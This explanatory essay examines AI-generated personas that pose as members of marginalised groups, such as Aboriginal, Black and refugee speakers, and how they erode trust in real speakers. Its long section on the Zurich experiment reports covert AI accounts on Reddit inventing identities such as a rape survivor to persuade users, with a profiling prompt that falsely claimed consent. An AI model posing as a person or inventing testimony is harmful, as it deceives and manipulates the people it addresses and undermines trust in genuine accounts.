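# AI impersonation of marginalised groups and its cost to the credibility of real speakers

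## What synthetic impersonation is

Synthetic impersonation is the use of AI-generated text, voice, images or video to present a speaker as a member of a social group when no such member exists. For example, a political consultant who is not a refugee could have a language model write a post that begins, "As a refugee, I can tell you most of us came for the money," and publish it from a social media account with an AI-generated photograph of a tired young man.

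Journalists documented several cases in 2026. One is "Jarren", an AI-generated Aboriginal wildlife presenter with close to 200,000 followers across Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. His creator is a South African man living in New Zealand, and many followers appear to think Jarren is real, according to Guenzler (2026), in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*. The Verge found dozens of TikTok accounts whose AI-generated owners, often Black women, wept and asked viewers to support their small businesses. The goods were cheap products from Shein and other mass sellers, sold at a large markup. One video drew 6.5 million views, according to Shopifreaks' *The Verge investigation finds AI-generated Black avatars selling Shein dropship products* (2026).

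Accounts like these take money and cause offence. They may also do a less visible harm by making audiences slower to believe real refugees, Aboriginal people and Black shop owners. A genuine speaker is a real person who belongs to a group and speaks as one of its members. An impersonator is the person or organisation that creates or runs an invented speaker.

### The conditions

A case counts as synthetic impersonation when it meets four conditions:

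- Someone uses AI-generated material to present a speaker to an audience.
- The words claim, or the face, voice and setting show, that the speaker belongs to a social group.
- No member of that group stands behind the speaker.
- The impersonator means the audience to believe otherwise, or lets it.

Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated* describes some videos in which Jarren appears in ochre body paint, with didgeridoo music playing. Viewers conclude that he is Aboriginal without him having to say so.

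His case also shows why the last condition covers letting an audience be misled as well as setting out to mislead it. The man who runs the pages describes them as "digitally created for education & awareness", according to Te Ao Māori News' *No mob, no country* (2026). A careful reader might infer from this that the speaker is synthetic, but almost every video online is digitally created. Clips also usually appear in people's feeds without the page's description, so this partial disclosure doesn't inform most viewers.

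### Cases that look similar

Cloning a named person is a different act, though it uses many of the same tools. In *Stolen Faces*, a November report from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Steel and colleagues (2026) traced at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted 3,201 videos in three months and drew 22.1 million plays. The operators took footage of real influencers, added AI voices and altered the lips to match. In one source clip, the American creator Ashley Hetherington talks about dating as a Christian woman. An Instagram account named Raven looped the first 21 seconds forwards and backwards for 200 seconds and made her appear to talk about Canadian job losses and Alberta's referendum. Another account made six reels from one clip of the creator Andrei Jikh. In one he appears to announce that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that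 Canada is building a future beyond the United States. None of the network's videos disclosed the use of AI.

Hetherington is a real person, so she can deny the words and point to her original video, but nobody can do that for an invented refugee. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin, 2023), a survey of how AI unsettles people's sense of who is speaking to them and why, also lists the impersonation of an individual and the imitation of a group's members as separate problems, because each calls for its own remedies. One video can still do both. If Raven's narrator had claimed to be Canadian, the video would have used Hetherington's stolen face to present an invented Canadian to viewers who did not recognise her.

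Fiction and role-play fall outside the definition because the audience knows the speaker isn't real. A novelist may narrate as a refugee without deceiving anyone, as long as readers can tell the work is fiction. When Orson Welles broadcast *The War of the Worlds* as mock news bulletins, some listeners believed the Martian invasion was real. Jain and colleagues write that newspapers exaggerated the panic, but that radio hosts gave disclaimers more often afterwards. Someone who cuts a scene from an AI-generated drama and reposts it as a refugee's own video is committing impersonation, even though the original was fiction.

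A member of a group who writes with AI help is still a genuine speaker. If a Syrian refugee drafts her account in Arabic and has a model put it into idiomatic English, the account is still hers. The tools serve some people less well than others, but that does not change who is speaking. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) cites research in which African American users found AI writing tools alienating, both when the tools failed to recognise their English and when the tools tried to imitate it.

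An openly labelled AI character also falls outside the definition because nobody is led to think it is a real person, though there may be other objections to it.

### Hard cases

The most difficult condition to apply is that no member of the group stands behind the speaker. Standing behind the speaker has to mean more than some human being's involvement. Atlanta Black Star's *Investigation Exposes AI Scammers Hijacking Real Women's Bodies And Creating Black 'Caricatures'* (2026) describes a scheme in which the operators laid an AI-generated Black woman's face over videos of a real Malaysian model and kept her movements. The woman in the footage is real, but she is not Black and she is not the one addressing the audience, so the scheme is synthetic impersonation as well as theft from the model.

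The reverse arrangement gives real words to an invented speaker. ISPR's *AI deepfake MCs are fooling millions on TikTok with fake news* (2026) reports that NPR found TikTok personas with fabricated faces and voices repeating real creators' speech exactly, including the stumbles and "ums". Suppose the original creator is a Black woman describing her own arrest, and the copy shows a different, invented Black woman. The words came from a member of the group, but she did not choose the invented speaker and cannot answer for it.

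A rough test is to ask who a follow-up question would reach. If a viewer asks the copy what happened next, the reply comes from its operator, who was not arrested, so the copy counts as synthetic impersonation. A rape survivor who appears behind an AI-generated face so that her attacker will not find her is a genuine speaker, because a question put to her reaches someone who lived through what she describes. The case for protecting her is strong, since anonymity can shield speakers from retaliation and stigma, as Jain and colleagues point out. A ghostwritten memoir is not impersonation either, for the same reason, provided that its subject has read it and vouches for it. A real person who invents the events is lying, which is an older problem than synthetic impersonation.

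Some cases remain hard to judge under this test. A member of a group might train a model on her own writing and let it answer strangers in her name, and it is unclear how far she stands behind a reply she has never seen. Software that makes call centre workers sound like white Americans seems to meet all four conditions, since the caller hears a white American who does not exist. But the worker may benefit, and Jain and colleagues leave open whether the practice reinforces prejudice or counters it. Showing that an act meets the definition is therefore not enough to show that it is wrong.

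One practical trouble remains. The survivor behind her avatar and the consultant behind his refugee can look exactly alike on a screen.

### Testimony and credibility

It matters who would answer the follow-up question because people learn from one another through testimony, which is telling others something so that they may believe it on the speaker's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* observes that most of what anyone knows about history, or about other people's lives, comes this way. Someone who has never crossed a border on foot, for example, relies mostly on testimony to know what it is like.

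On the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's account, something can be testimony either because a speaker reasonably intends to convey information or because a hearer reasonably takes it as conveying information. The fake refugee's post is testimony to its readers in the second sense, even though the refugee doesn't exist. The only person who intends to tell them anything is the consultant, whose word they mistake for a refugee's.

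How much weight hearers give a speaker's word depends on her credibility, meaning how honest and competent on the matter they take her to be. A listener may accept that a refugee knows what the camp was like but still suspect her of exaggerating to win asylum. Hearers have to judge quickly, so they rely on generalisations about kinds of people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* gives the family doctor as an example and treats such generalisations as unavoidable. Some are reliable, but prejudiced ones can leave a speaker with a credibility deficit, which is less credibility than her honesty and knowledge warrant.

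A marginalised group is one whose members have less social power than others and are often believed less because of who they are. Synthetic impersonation can imitate people from any group. *The AI avatars rallying Australians to their cause* (Jackson, 2025) describes an invented woman in a sharp blazer who urges viewers to join anti-immigration marches. A few such fakes probably do little harm to the credibility of real city professionals, whom few listeners doubt, but they do more harm to a group that is already often disbelieved.

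### What AI changed

Human hoaxers could do all of this, but slowly, and the first thing AI did was reduce the work. Somebody made the woman in the blazer by typing a few words into a video generator. 404 Media's *Inside the Booming 'AI Pimping' Industry*, which reviewed more than 1,000 AI-generated Instagram accounts, called it "trivially easy" to make such accounts and earn money from them with off-the-shelf tools.

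Later cases involved many more accounts. Digital Humanities Now's *AI Blackface* reports that a joint investigation found more than 100 accounts, run from 34 countries, that showed sexualised AI-generated Black women. The BBC's own report on accounts of this type led TikTok to ban 20 of them, according to The Namibian's *AI videos of sexualised black women removed from TikTok after BBC investigation*. In American politics, The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) describes 304 TikTok accounts with AI faces, voices and personalities. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* notes that some characters appeared on multiple accounts, including a Black woman in a red MAGA cap. Operators can now present a Black supporter without finding a real one or hiring an actor. TikTok reviewed the accounts and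 concluded that they belonged to spammers seeking engagement, with no sign of a covert influence operation. TikTok may be right about the motive, but viewers who took the woman in the cap for a real voter were still mistaken.

An invented speaker can now also keep up a conversation. Fake dating profiles used to rely on a fixed story and a few photographs, whereas an AI persona can adapt to the person it is talking to. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes groups of AI agents with lasting identities and memories, photorealistic faces and slang to suit the setting, which adjust to the responses they get with little human oversight. This is largely a forecast of what such systems could do. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes these swarms from sets of synthetic personas that human operators still largely direct. A prompt, fluent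 answer to a follow-up question therefore no longer shows that the speaker has had the experience they describe. Researchers from the University of Zurich relied on this sort of fluency when their undisclosed AI accounts debated Reddit users, in one case as a rape survivor.

The evidence is most mixed on how fluently models can imitate a group's own way of speaking. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) gave three models almost exactly the instruction an impersonator would give, which was to tell their life story as an African American man or woman from a particular city. The models got the grammar wrong. One of them, from Meta's Llama family, used the habitual "be" (as in "he be doing too much", for something he does regularly) only 14% as often as human speakers. The stories were also stereotyped, with absent fathers,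 gangs, and basketball or the army as the way out, and they repeated the same phrases. De Timmerman and colleagues took 100 stretches of recorded conversation and had models write the next turn. All of the models used less African American English than the real speakers had, and the one that was best at recognising the dialect's grammar used the least.

These were small models from 2024 and 2025, much weaker than those an impersonator can rent at the end of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the best imitation now available. The errors may not matter much to an impersonator anyway. A Black listener might notice the missing "be", but a white listener who knows the dialect mainly from television probably would not, and may find a life story more authentic because it is made of stereotypes. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) found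 little evidence that people could tell AI-written text from human-written text, even on health advice.

### Whether difficulty once protected groups

Jain and colleagues argue that before language models, it was "much harder for outsiders" to present themselves as members of a group. Members could therefore act as "stewards of their own culture", with some influence over how others saw them and how they saw themselves. Outsiders who speak through a model may not notice its biases, and so spread a distorted picture under the group's name.

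Jain and colleagues offer a weak example of synthetic impersonation. Māori activists objected when they learned that OpenAI had trained Whisper, its speech recognition system, on thousands of hours of their language. Whisper turns speech into text, so it does not give anyone a Māori voice or face. The objection is more about who may use a people's language, which Jain and colleagues also discuss.

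Jarren fits the argument better. He has no surname, no Elders and no mob (the word many Aboriginal people use for their own people), and Te Ao Māori News reports that no Aboriginal community recognises him. If a man had turned up in person with that story, people would soon have asked about his family. Jarren gathered his following online without answering such questions. Peter Lucas-Jones, a Māori AI specialist, told the same outlet that "authenticity is everything when it comes to language and culture" (*Man behind 'digital blackface' controversy revealed as living in NZ*, 2026).

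The claim is too broad as history. White performers in blackface shaped how Americans saw Black people for generations, though their imitations were poor. Jain and colleagues give no evidence of how much control groups ever had. At most, the difficulty of imitation protected groups from outsiders posing convincingly as members at length, which took knowledge that few outsiders had. It never stopped outsiders from talking about a group.

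Models may fill that gap with outsiders' ideas. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) had GPT-4 answer as a member of a group, then compared its answers with those of real members and of outsiders imitating members. In many instances GPT-4's answers were closer to the outsiders'. The paper's explanation is that text naming an identity is often about the group, and outsiders write much of it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that simulated Middle Eastern and Hispanic speakers described themselves with more of the words that set a group apart, and with less variety, than simulated speakers of other ethnicities. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models may do better. Where the pattern holds, audiences hear outsiders' existing ideas about a group while believing they come from a member.

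## Borrowing the authority of lived experience

Impersonators often choose marginalised identities because, on some subjects, listeners think that belonging to a group entitles a speaker to a hearing that an argument alone would not. Anyone might oppose Black Lives Matter, but a speaker who says "As a Black man, I oppose Black Lives Matter" also suggests that he has watched the movement affect people like him.

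The second sentence is also harder to challenge. A white reader who disagrees has to tell a Black man that he is wrong about racism, and many would rather say nothing. Readers also expect a Black man to support the movement, so when one seems to oppose it, they may assume he must have strong reasons. Courts sometimes give extra weight to statements against a speaker's own interest for a similar reason.

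### When membership counts as evidence

A speaker's word deserves extra weight when she has had experiences that her listeners lack. A rape survivor knows what the police asked her and which friends stopped calling, so listeners have good reason to believe her about these things unless something suggests that she is lying or mistaken. Her experience is weaker evidence about how the police treat survivors in general, though it counts for more if many others report the same thing. She may know no more than anyone else about whether longer sentences would deter rapists.

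Membership of a group is only a rough guide to what a person has experienced. A particular Black man may never have been stopped by the police, but when he begins a sentence with "as a Black man", listeners tend to assume experiences he hasn't mentioned.

An obvious objection is that a speaker's identity doesn't show whether a claim is true. Black people disagree with one another about Black Lives Matter, so being Black can't settle who is right, and a bad argument doesn't improve when a refugee makes it. A reader made a similar point in a comment on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, a news story about the University of Zurich experiment. The reader argued that a post's effect comes from its words and that everyone on the forum is pseudonymous anyway.

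The objection holds for arguments, which a reader can check without knowing who wrote them, but not for testimony. She has only the speaker's word for a statement like "my boss threatened to have me deported", so it gives her no evidence if nobody lived through the event.

Many online posts mix argument and testimony. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that one of the Zurich accounts claimed to have worked as a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. Its arguments may have been good, but readers who gave them extra weight because of that experience were relying on invented testimony.

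### Two human precedents

People borrowed this kind of authority long before language models could help them. In 2011 Tom MacMaster, an American postgraduate student at the University of Edinburgh, spent four months writing a blog called *A Gay Girl in Damascus*. He wrote it as Amina Arraf, a Syrian American lesbian living through the uprising against the Assad government. MacMaster later said that readers would have thought him too closely tied to the United States if he had written under his own name, and that Amina would have more credibility. In June, posing as her cousin, he posted that armed men had seized her. More than 10,000 people joined a Facebook page calling for her release. Then a woman in London said that the photographs of Amina were of her, and journalists traced the blog to MacMaster.

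MacMaster said he had harmed no one and that the facts on the blog were true. Sami Hamwi, the pseudonymous Damascus editor of a gay news site, disagreed. He had investigated Amina's arrest himself, at some risk. In remarks published by the Mail & Guardian, he said the hoax "might have caused doubts about the authenticity of our blogs, stories, and us". PEN International's *"Gay Girl in Damascus" Blog Case A Hoax* asked supporters to drop Amina from their appeals and restated the organisation's concern for real writers in Syria.

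*"Gay Girl in Damascus" comes out as Tom MacMaster*, in +972 Magazine, suggests that the hoax probably did activists little harm because the Assad government had so little credibility by comparison. That may be true of the activists' contest with the government, but it is less reassuring for gay bloggers, who also needed foreign readers to believe that they existed. Nobody measured the hoax's effect in either case.

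The Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" funded by the Russian government, worked on a much larger scale. Its staff ran thousands of Twitter accounts before and after the 2016 American election, many under invented American identities. *Black trolls matter* (Freelon, Bossetta and colleagues, 2022) analysed 5.2 million of the agency's tweets and identified 107 accounts that posed as Black Americans. Of these accounts' tweets, 75.1% drew at least one like, 73.1% at least one retweet and 42.9% at least one reply. Accounts posing as conservatives came a distant second on all three measures.

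Earlier researchers had grouped the agency's Black personas with its other left-wing ones, which hid the difference between them. When Freelon and colleagues separated them, the 107 Black personas had 22.7 million likes, retweets and replies, against 4.6 million for the 111 others. The conservative personas drew more in total, about 25 million, but they posted almost three times as many tweets as the Black personas. The agency doesn't seem to have faked the Black personas' popularity, since its own accounts supplied under 1% of their retweets and replies.

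Engagement doesn't prove that readers believed the tweets, because people also reply to posts to argue with them. The statistical models controlled for follower numbers, images and links, but not for each tweet's topic, so some of the attention may have gone to the topic, such as a police shooting, rather than to the speaker's apparent race. The data also don't show who liked and shared the tweets.

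### The Zurich experiment

An experiment on real readers might better show whether a borrowed identity persuades. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran covert AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind, even in part. The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments.

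The researchers started with 34 accounts, as Ho reported in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Within two weeks, Reddit had hidden the posts of 21 of them from other users. The other 13 kept posting, and by the end the accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments.

When the forum's moderators told members what had happened, they listed identities the accounts had assumed, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient whom a foreign hospital had treated badly (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*). 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* printed some of the comments in full. The supposed rape victim says that a 22-year-old woman targeted him when he was 15, then adds that he isn't especially traumatised and is tired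 of hearing demands for equal attention to male victims. The supposed Black man says there are few better topics for a "victim game" than being Black.

Both invented men therefore speak against what readers would expect their group to want. A real survivor might hold the same view and would be entitled to say so, but here nobody had been through anything that could support it.

### How the comments were made and what they achieved

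*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' unsigned draft, describes the procedure. A program removed posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. Language models wrote 16 possible replies to each post. Another model judged the replies in a knockout tournament, and one of the accounts posted the winner, usually within the hour. The researchers said one of them had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

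| Condition | What the models had to work with | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and a profile of its author | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community aligned | The post, with a model further trained on comments that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | Whatever they liked | 3% | 2–3% |

To build the profiles, a separate model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The model's instructions falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the wording.

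Personalising the replies made little or no measurable difference. The personalised replies, which press coverage emphasised, did better than 99% of the forum's regular commenters, but the generic replies did almost as well, and the two intervals overlap almost completely.

The comparison with human commenters is weak. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded more than half because they were later deleted, leaving 478. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would exaggerate the AI's success. The Decoder counts 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%, although that total probably includes follow-up replies and comments on deleted posts. Random assignment covered only the AI conditions, so the 3% figure for human commenters comes from people who chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make, while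 each AI comment was selected over 15 alternatives.

Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, add that the researchers did not control for other bots, trolls or how the delta system works. Some of the accounts may have been persuading other language models. Users may also award deltas out of courtesy, for example because refusing one would seem cold after reading a stranger's account of being raped.

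The general result is still plausible. The philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic (*"The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen"*, 2025) that it fits laboratory findings, in which AI is more persuasive than most people.

### Whether the false identities did the persuading

The experiment can't answer this because its conditions varied the information the models received about the reader and how the researchers had trained them. No condition required or forbade the models to invent an identity, and the draft never mentions the invented identities. The Decoder supposed that they belonged to the personalised condition, but nothing in the draft supports this.

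The comments survive because Reddit let the moderators release an archive. For *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to code 1,532 of them. They found a first-person identity claim in 42.9% and a claim to personal experience in 64.7%. The first figure covers occupations such as lawyer as well as identities such as survivor or immigrant, so the share that posed as members of marginalised groups must be smaller. In earlier research they cite, most human counter-arguments on the forum contained no claim to authority of any kind.

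It is unclear why the models invented so many life stories. The community-aligned model had learned from comments that won deltas, and some of those comments presumably came from people describing real experiences. The tournament may also have favoured replies with a personal story. In either case, the procedure would have selected for false testimony without anyone asking for it, although a researcher then approved each comment.

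The archive doesn't record which condition or model produced each comment, so nobody can recover the comparison from it. Counting deltas for comments with and without an invented identity wouldn't settle the matter either, because the models chose when to invent one and may have done so on subjects where people were readier to change their minds. A proper test would randomly assign consenting readers to see the same argument with or without "as a Black man".

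The experiment shows that AI impersonators could pass as real people. The researchers report that no user suggested that AI might have written the comments.

### The defence and the response

The researchers argued that they could not have asked for consent because people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them, and malicious operators would give no warning. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. This appears to conflict with The Decoder's report that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

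Even if the case for secrecy justifies hiding that the accounts were AI, it doesn't explain why one of them had to pose as a rape survivor, since a covert account can argue about sexual violence without claiming to have suffered it.

The moderators rejected the case for secrecy as well. They pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" authorised by the ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting it again. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts broke Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation by posting claims such as "I am a black man" when this was "manifestly untrue". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked on social media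 whether members would still trust that they were talking to people.

Before the study began, the university's ethics committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher but said that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. Within days the researchers had decided not to publish. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they also apologised to the forum's members and said they had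 permanently stopped using the data.

### Bush Legend

The Zurich accounts stated their identities outright, but Jarren, the AI-generated presenter of the Bush Legend wildlife pages, hardly needs to because he appears as an Aboriginal man in ochre. Most of what he says about snakes and kangaroos would be equally true or false from anyone, but his appearance makes it seem that he learned it from his elders and from the land.

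Keagan Mason, who runs the pages, had earlier used AI-generated Māori presenters for a channel of made-up news. Jarren first appeared in December 2025, and the pages had nearly 200,000 followers by mid-January. Mason invited them to subscribe for $2.99 a month.

Accounts differ on how openly Mason disclosed his use of AI. Tamika Worrell, a senior lecturer in Critical Indigenous Studies at Macquarie University, writes in Live Science that the page descriptions mentioned AI visuals and that some videos carried a watermark or caption. Guenzler reports that the videos had no AI label on Facebook or Instagram, and that the pages used filters to delete comments identifying them as AI-generated. Both accounts could be true if Mason disclosed the AI in some places but not others, though the filters are hard to explain if he wanted viewers to know.

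Mason did not respond to Guenzler's request for comment. Instead, he answered his critics through the avatar, an invented Aboriginal man named Jarren. Those critics included Aboriginal people who questioned whether the avatar should exist. In a video, Jarren says that he isn't there to represent any culture or group, that the channel is simply about animal stories, and that anyone who dislikes it can scroll on.

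Worrell responds by asking why the videos' maker insists on using the likeness of an Aboriginal man if they are only about animals. Mason could have used his own face or a cartoon, which weakens any defence that a presenter needs a face and that this one is friendly and well informed. The ochre and didgeridoo music add nothing to a fact about a wombat, but they probably help attract followers.

Worrell calls the practice "AI Blakface", using a spelling of "Black" that many Aboriginal people have adopted for themselves. Her central complaint is that Mason has no Aboriginal relatives or community to answer to if Jarren gets something wrong or shares what he shouldn't. Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, argues in Te Ao Māori News that AI has no kinship or cultural obligations, so it can't respect rules about who may share certain stories and images. Corey Tutt, a Kamilaroi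 man who founded the science charity DeadlyScience, worries about generated faces that resemble people who have died. He also says non-Indigenous organisations are increasingly using AI to "manufacture cultural legitimacy".

Critics also complain about competition. Janke says that Jarren takes space from real First Nations voices, and would rather see real Indigenous rangers. Reconciliation SA, a South Australian organisation, argues that Aboriginal creators already have less money, equipment and visibility, and now have to compete with fabricated identities designed for mass appeal. This is plausible, since attention is limited and Jarren's videos can be made without travelling or waiting for an animal to appear. But none of the critics shows that a particular ranger lost viewers to Jarren, and some people who enjoyed the videos may have looked for real presenters afterwards.

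Losing an audience is also different from losing credibility, because viewers who never come across a real ranger have not decided to disbelieve one. Worrell's most direct evidence about attitudes is a set of comments under the videos that praised Jarren while denigrating all other Indigenous people. She doesn't say how many there were, and the commenters may have held those views long before they saw him. But her examples suggest that a flattering portrait of a group can do harm, as ridicule can. Worrell describes such content as "more palatable" than contact with actual Indigenous people. Jarren never mentions stolen land or asks his viewers for anything more than a subscription, and some of them may come to resent real Aboriginal people who do.

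## Fabricated speakers who discredit a group

An invented speaker can also discredit a group by appearing to confess to a stereotype about it. If a white commentator claims that Black women sell their food benefits for cash, listeners can ask for evidence or attribute the claim to prejudice. But a fabricated video of a Black woman cheerfully explaining how she does it looks like evidence, because she seems to be speaking from experience and to have no reason to invent something that makes her look bad.

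A fake like this does much of its harm among viewers who never learn that the woman doesn't exist.

### The food-benefit videos

In autumn 2025, a shutdown of the US federal government threatened November payments from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, still often called food stamps), which helps about 42 million Americans buy food. Meanwhile, AI-generated videos of supposed recipients spread on social media. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found several that drew millions of views within days. The videos mostly showed Black women arguing with shop staff, stealing groceries or boasting about living on benefits without a job, according to KFF's *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients*.

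In a clip made with OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 and quoted in AfroTech's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Depicts Black Woman Selling Food Stamps For Cash*, a Black woman says she gets more than $2,500 a month in food stamps and sells $2,000 worth for $1,200 to $1,500 in cash. Another clip shows a woman using her benefits card to buy fast food. At least one clip predates the crisis. Black Enterprise's *Internet Enraged Over Racist AI Videos Depicting Black Women* found that a scene of a woman in a hair bonnet shouting in a government office dated from July, and that it went viral again once it could pass as news.

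Many of the videos are set in grocery stores. The folklorist Tom Mould told HuffPost that this is where many Americans suspect fraud, because they see strangers swipe EBT cards and judge what they buy (HuffPost's *This Racist SNAP Video Is Everywhere Online*). Shoppers with these suspicions can now watch a fabricated EBT user admit to fraud.

KFF links the videos to the "welfare queen", a decades-old stereotype of a Black woman who cheats the benefits system to avoid work. People have used the stereotype to justify cutting public assistance, and AI now lets anyone fabricate first-hand testimony for it.

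### What Fox News reported

On 31 October, Fox News Digital published an article headlined "SNAP Beneficiaries Threaten to Ransack Stores Over Government Shutdown". Its evidence included AI-generated TikTok videos of women who did not exist. One said it was the taxpayer's job to feed her children. Another said she had seven children by "seven different baby daddies" and that none of the fathers was any good. According to TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries’ Complaints*, the article also cited Brett Cooper, a Fox contributor who had called a video "insane" on her YouTube channel. Blavity points out that people on social media had warned that the clips were AI-generated before Fox published the article.

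Fox rewrote the article that weekend under the headline "AI Videos of SNAP Beneficiaries Complaining About Cuts Go Viral". An editor's note said the earlier version had covered apparently AI-generated videos without noting what they were.

Techdirt objects that this note misdescribes the error. Fox published the article because it believed that real recipients were making real threats, so the article had no subject once the videos were identified as synthetic. The new version still referred to "the same woman" as if she were real. Futurism adds that the rewritten article still portrayed recipients as spoiled. Fox thus kept much of the conclusion it had drawn from the videos, even though it no longer relied on them as evidence.

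### What federal figures say

The latest federal figures available at the time covered the 2023 fiscal year. Over 35% of recipients were white and nearly 26% were Black, with no race recorded for 17%, according to a summary by the anti-hunger organisation FRAC (2025). About 39% of recipients were children and 20% were elderly, according to the USDA, which runs the programme, so more than half were in age groups that few would expect to work. Among recipient households with children, 55% had earnings from work.

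Futurism puts the average benefit at $177 per person a month. At that rate, the $2,500 in the Sora clip would be the combined benefit of about 14 people.

These figures contradict the picture of a typical recipient as a Black woman who refuses to work, but they don't rule out that some recipients sell their benefits. KFF's statement that more than 98% of recipients were eligible doesn't rule it out either, since an eligible person can still sell her benefits. The stronger objection to the videos is that even a real confession would be very weak evidence about 42 million people. Fox's first headline nevertheless attributed the threats to "SNAP Beneficiaries" in general.

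### The sexualised accounts

The makers of the food-benefit videos may have wanted attention, political effect or both. In March 2026, the BBC and Riddance, a newsletter about AI-generated media, exposed accounts featuring sexualised AI-generated Black women. Many of these accounts led viewers to websites selling explicit content, so their makers were more clearly after money.

*TikTok Shuts Accounts Using AI to Sexualize Black Women For Profit* (Sakwa K, 2026) reports at least 60 accounts, most of them on Instagram, while Riddance's own total was more than 100. According to Atlanta Black Star, about a third of the Instagram pages also had a TikTok profile for the same character. The lower total may cover only accounts that linked to paid explicit sites, since AfroTech reports that 60 had such links and others did not. However, Women's Agenda's *Social media accounts banned for using AI without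 disclosure* says that only several of the 60 had them. The accounts were spread over 34 countries, which suggests that many people were copying a profitable formula, though one operator could run accounts in several places.

The account names used words such as "ebony", "noir" and "dark", and posts included lines like "loves white men". None of the 60 accounts disclosed the use of AI, but Women's Agenda reports that the paid sites did. Customers could therefore find out that the woman was artificial, but the much larger audience watching for free was not told.

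One account used the body and movements of Riya Ulan, a Malaysian model, under an AI-generated Black face. Sakwa K reports that a single altered video drew 35 million views on TikTok and 173 million on Instagram, and puts its viewership at roughly 47 times that of Ulan's original post. Ulan says she reported the account repeatedly before TikTok acted. She told the BBC she wasn't sure what concerned her more, the use of her video to sell explicit content or the fact that "people actually believe in that".

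Operators also copy Black women. Black Enterprise's *TikTok And Instagram Nix AI-Influencers That Cosplay Black Women* reports that Josephine, a 21-year-old creator in Sierra Leone, found an AI-generated woman with unnaturally dark skin repeating a dance Josephine had posted almost four years earlier. The copy drew far more views than her video. She told Glamour UK that it looked like a "sloppy caricature of me". Indicator's *How AI-generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* reports on half a dozen synthetic influencers, with about a million Instagram followers between them, who gained attention through fake photographs with celebrities. All but one had a profile on Fanvue, a subscription site that allows AI-generated personas.

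Angel Nulani, one of the researchers who worked with the BBC, called the accounts racist because they continue "a long history of the exploitation of black people". Their link to credibility is less direct than that of the food-benefit videos, because the characters make few claims that a viewer could believe or doubt. But they suggest that Black women are always sexually available, particularly to white men, an old stereotype that has given people an excuse to disbelieve Black women who report rape. The investigation documented what the accounts posted and how many people watched, but it did not establish whether any viewer came to trust real Black women less.

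### #YourSlipIsShowing

More than a decade earlier, trolls were manually creating fake Black women whose posts reflected badly on real ones. On the Friday before Father's Day in June 2014, Shafiqah Hudson, a Black feminist, saw a tweet from an unfamiliar account under the hashtag #EndFathersDay. It complained about white women "stealing our good black mens". The grammar seemed wrong to Hudson, and so did the idea that Black women wanted to abolish Father's Day because of interracial dating, as Hampton (2019) recounts in *The Black Feminists Behind #YourSlipIsShowing*.

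The accounts belonged to young men who organised on the message board 4chan and called their campaign Operation: Lollipop. Vice's *What the Internet's Most Infamous Trolls Tell Us About Online Feminism* reports that they had posed as Black and Asian activists since at least August 2013 and kept a record of their successes on Tumblr. Another of their hashtags was #WhitesCantBeRaped. According to The Outline, they aimed to deepen divisions between white feminists and feminists of colour and to provoke conservative pundits. Pundits could cite the fake posts as evidence that Black feminists hated men, without finding a real Black feminist who said so.

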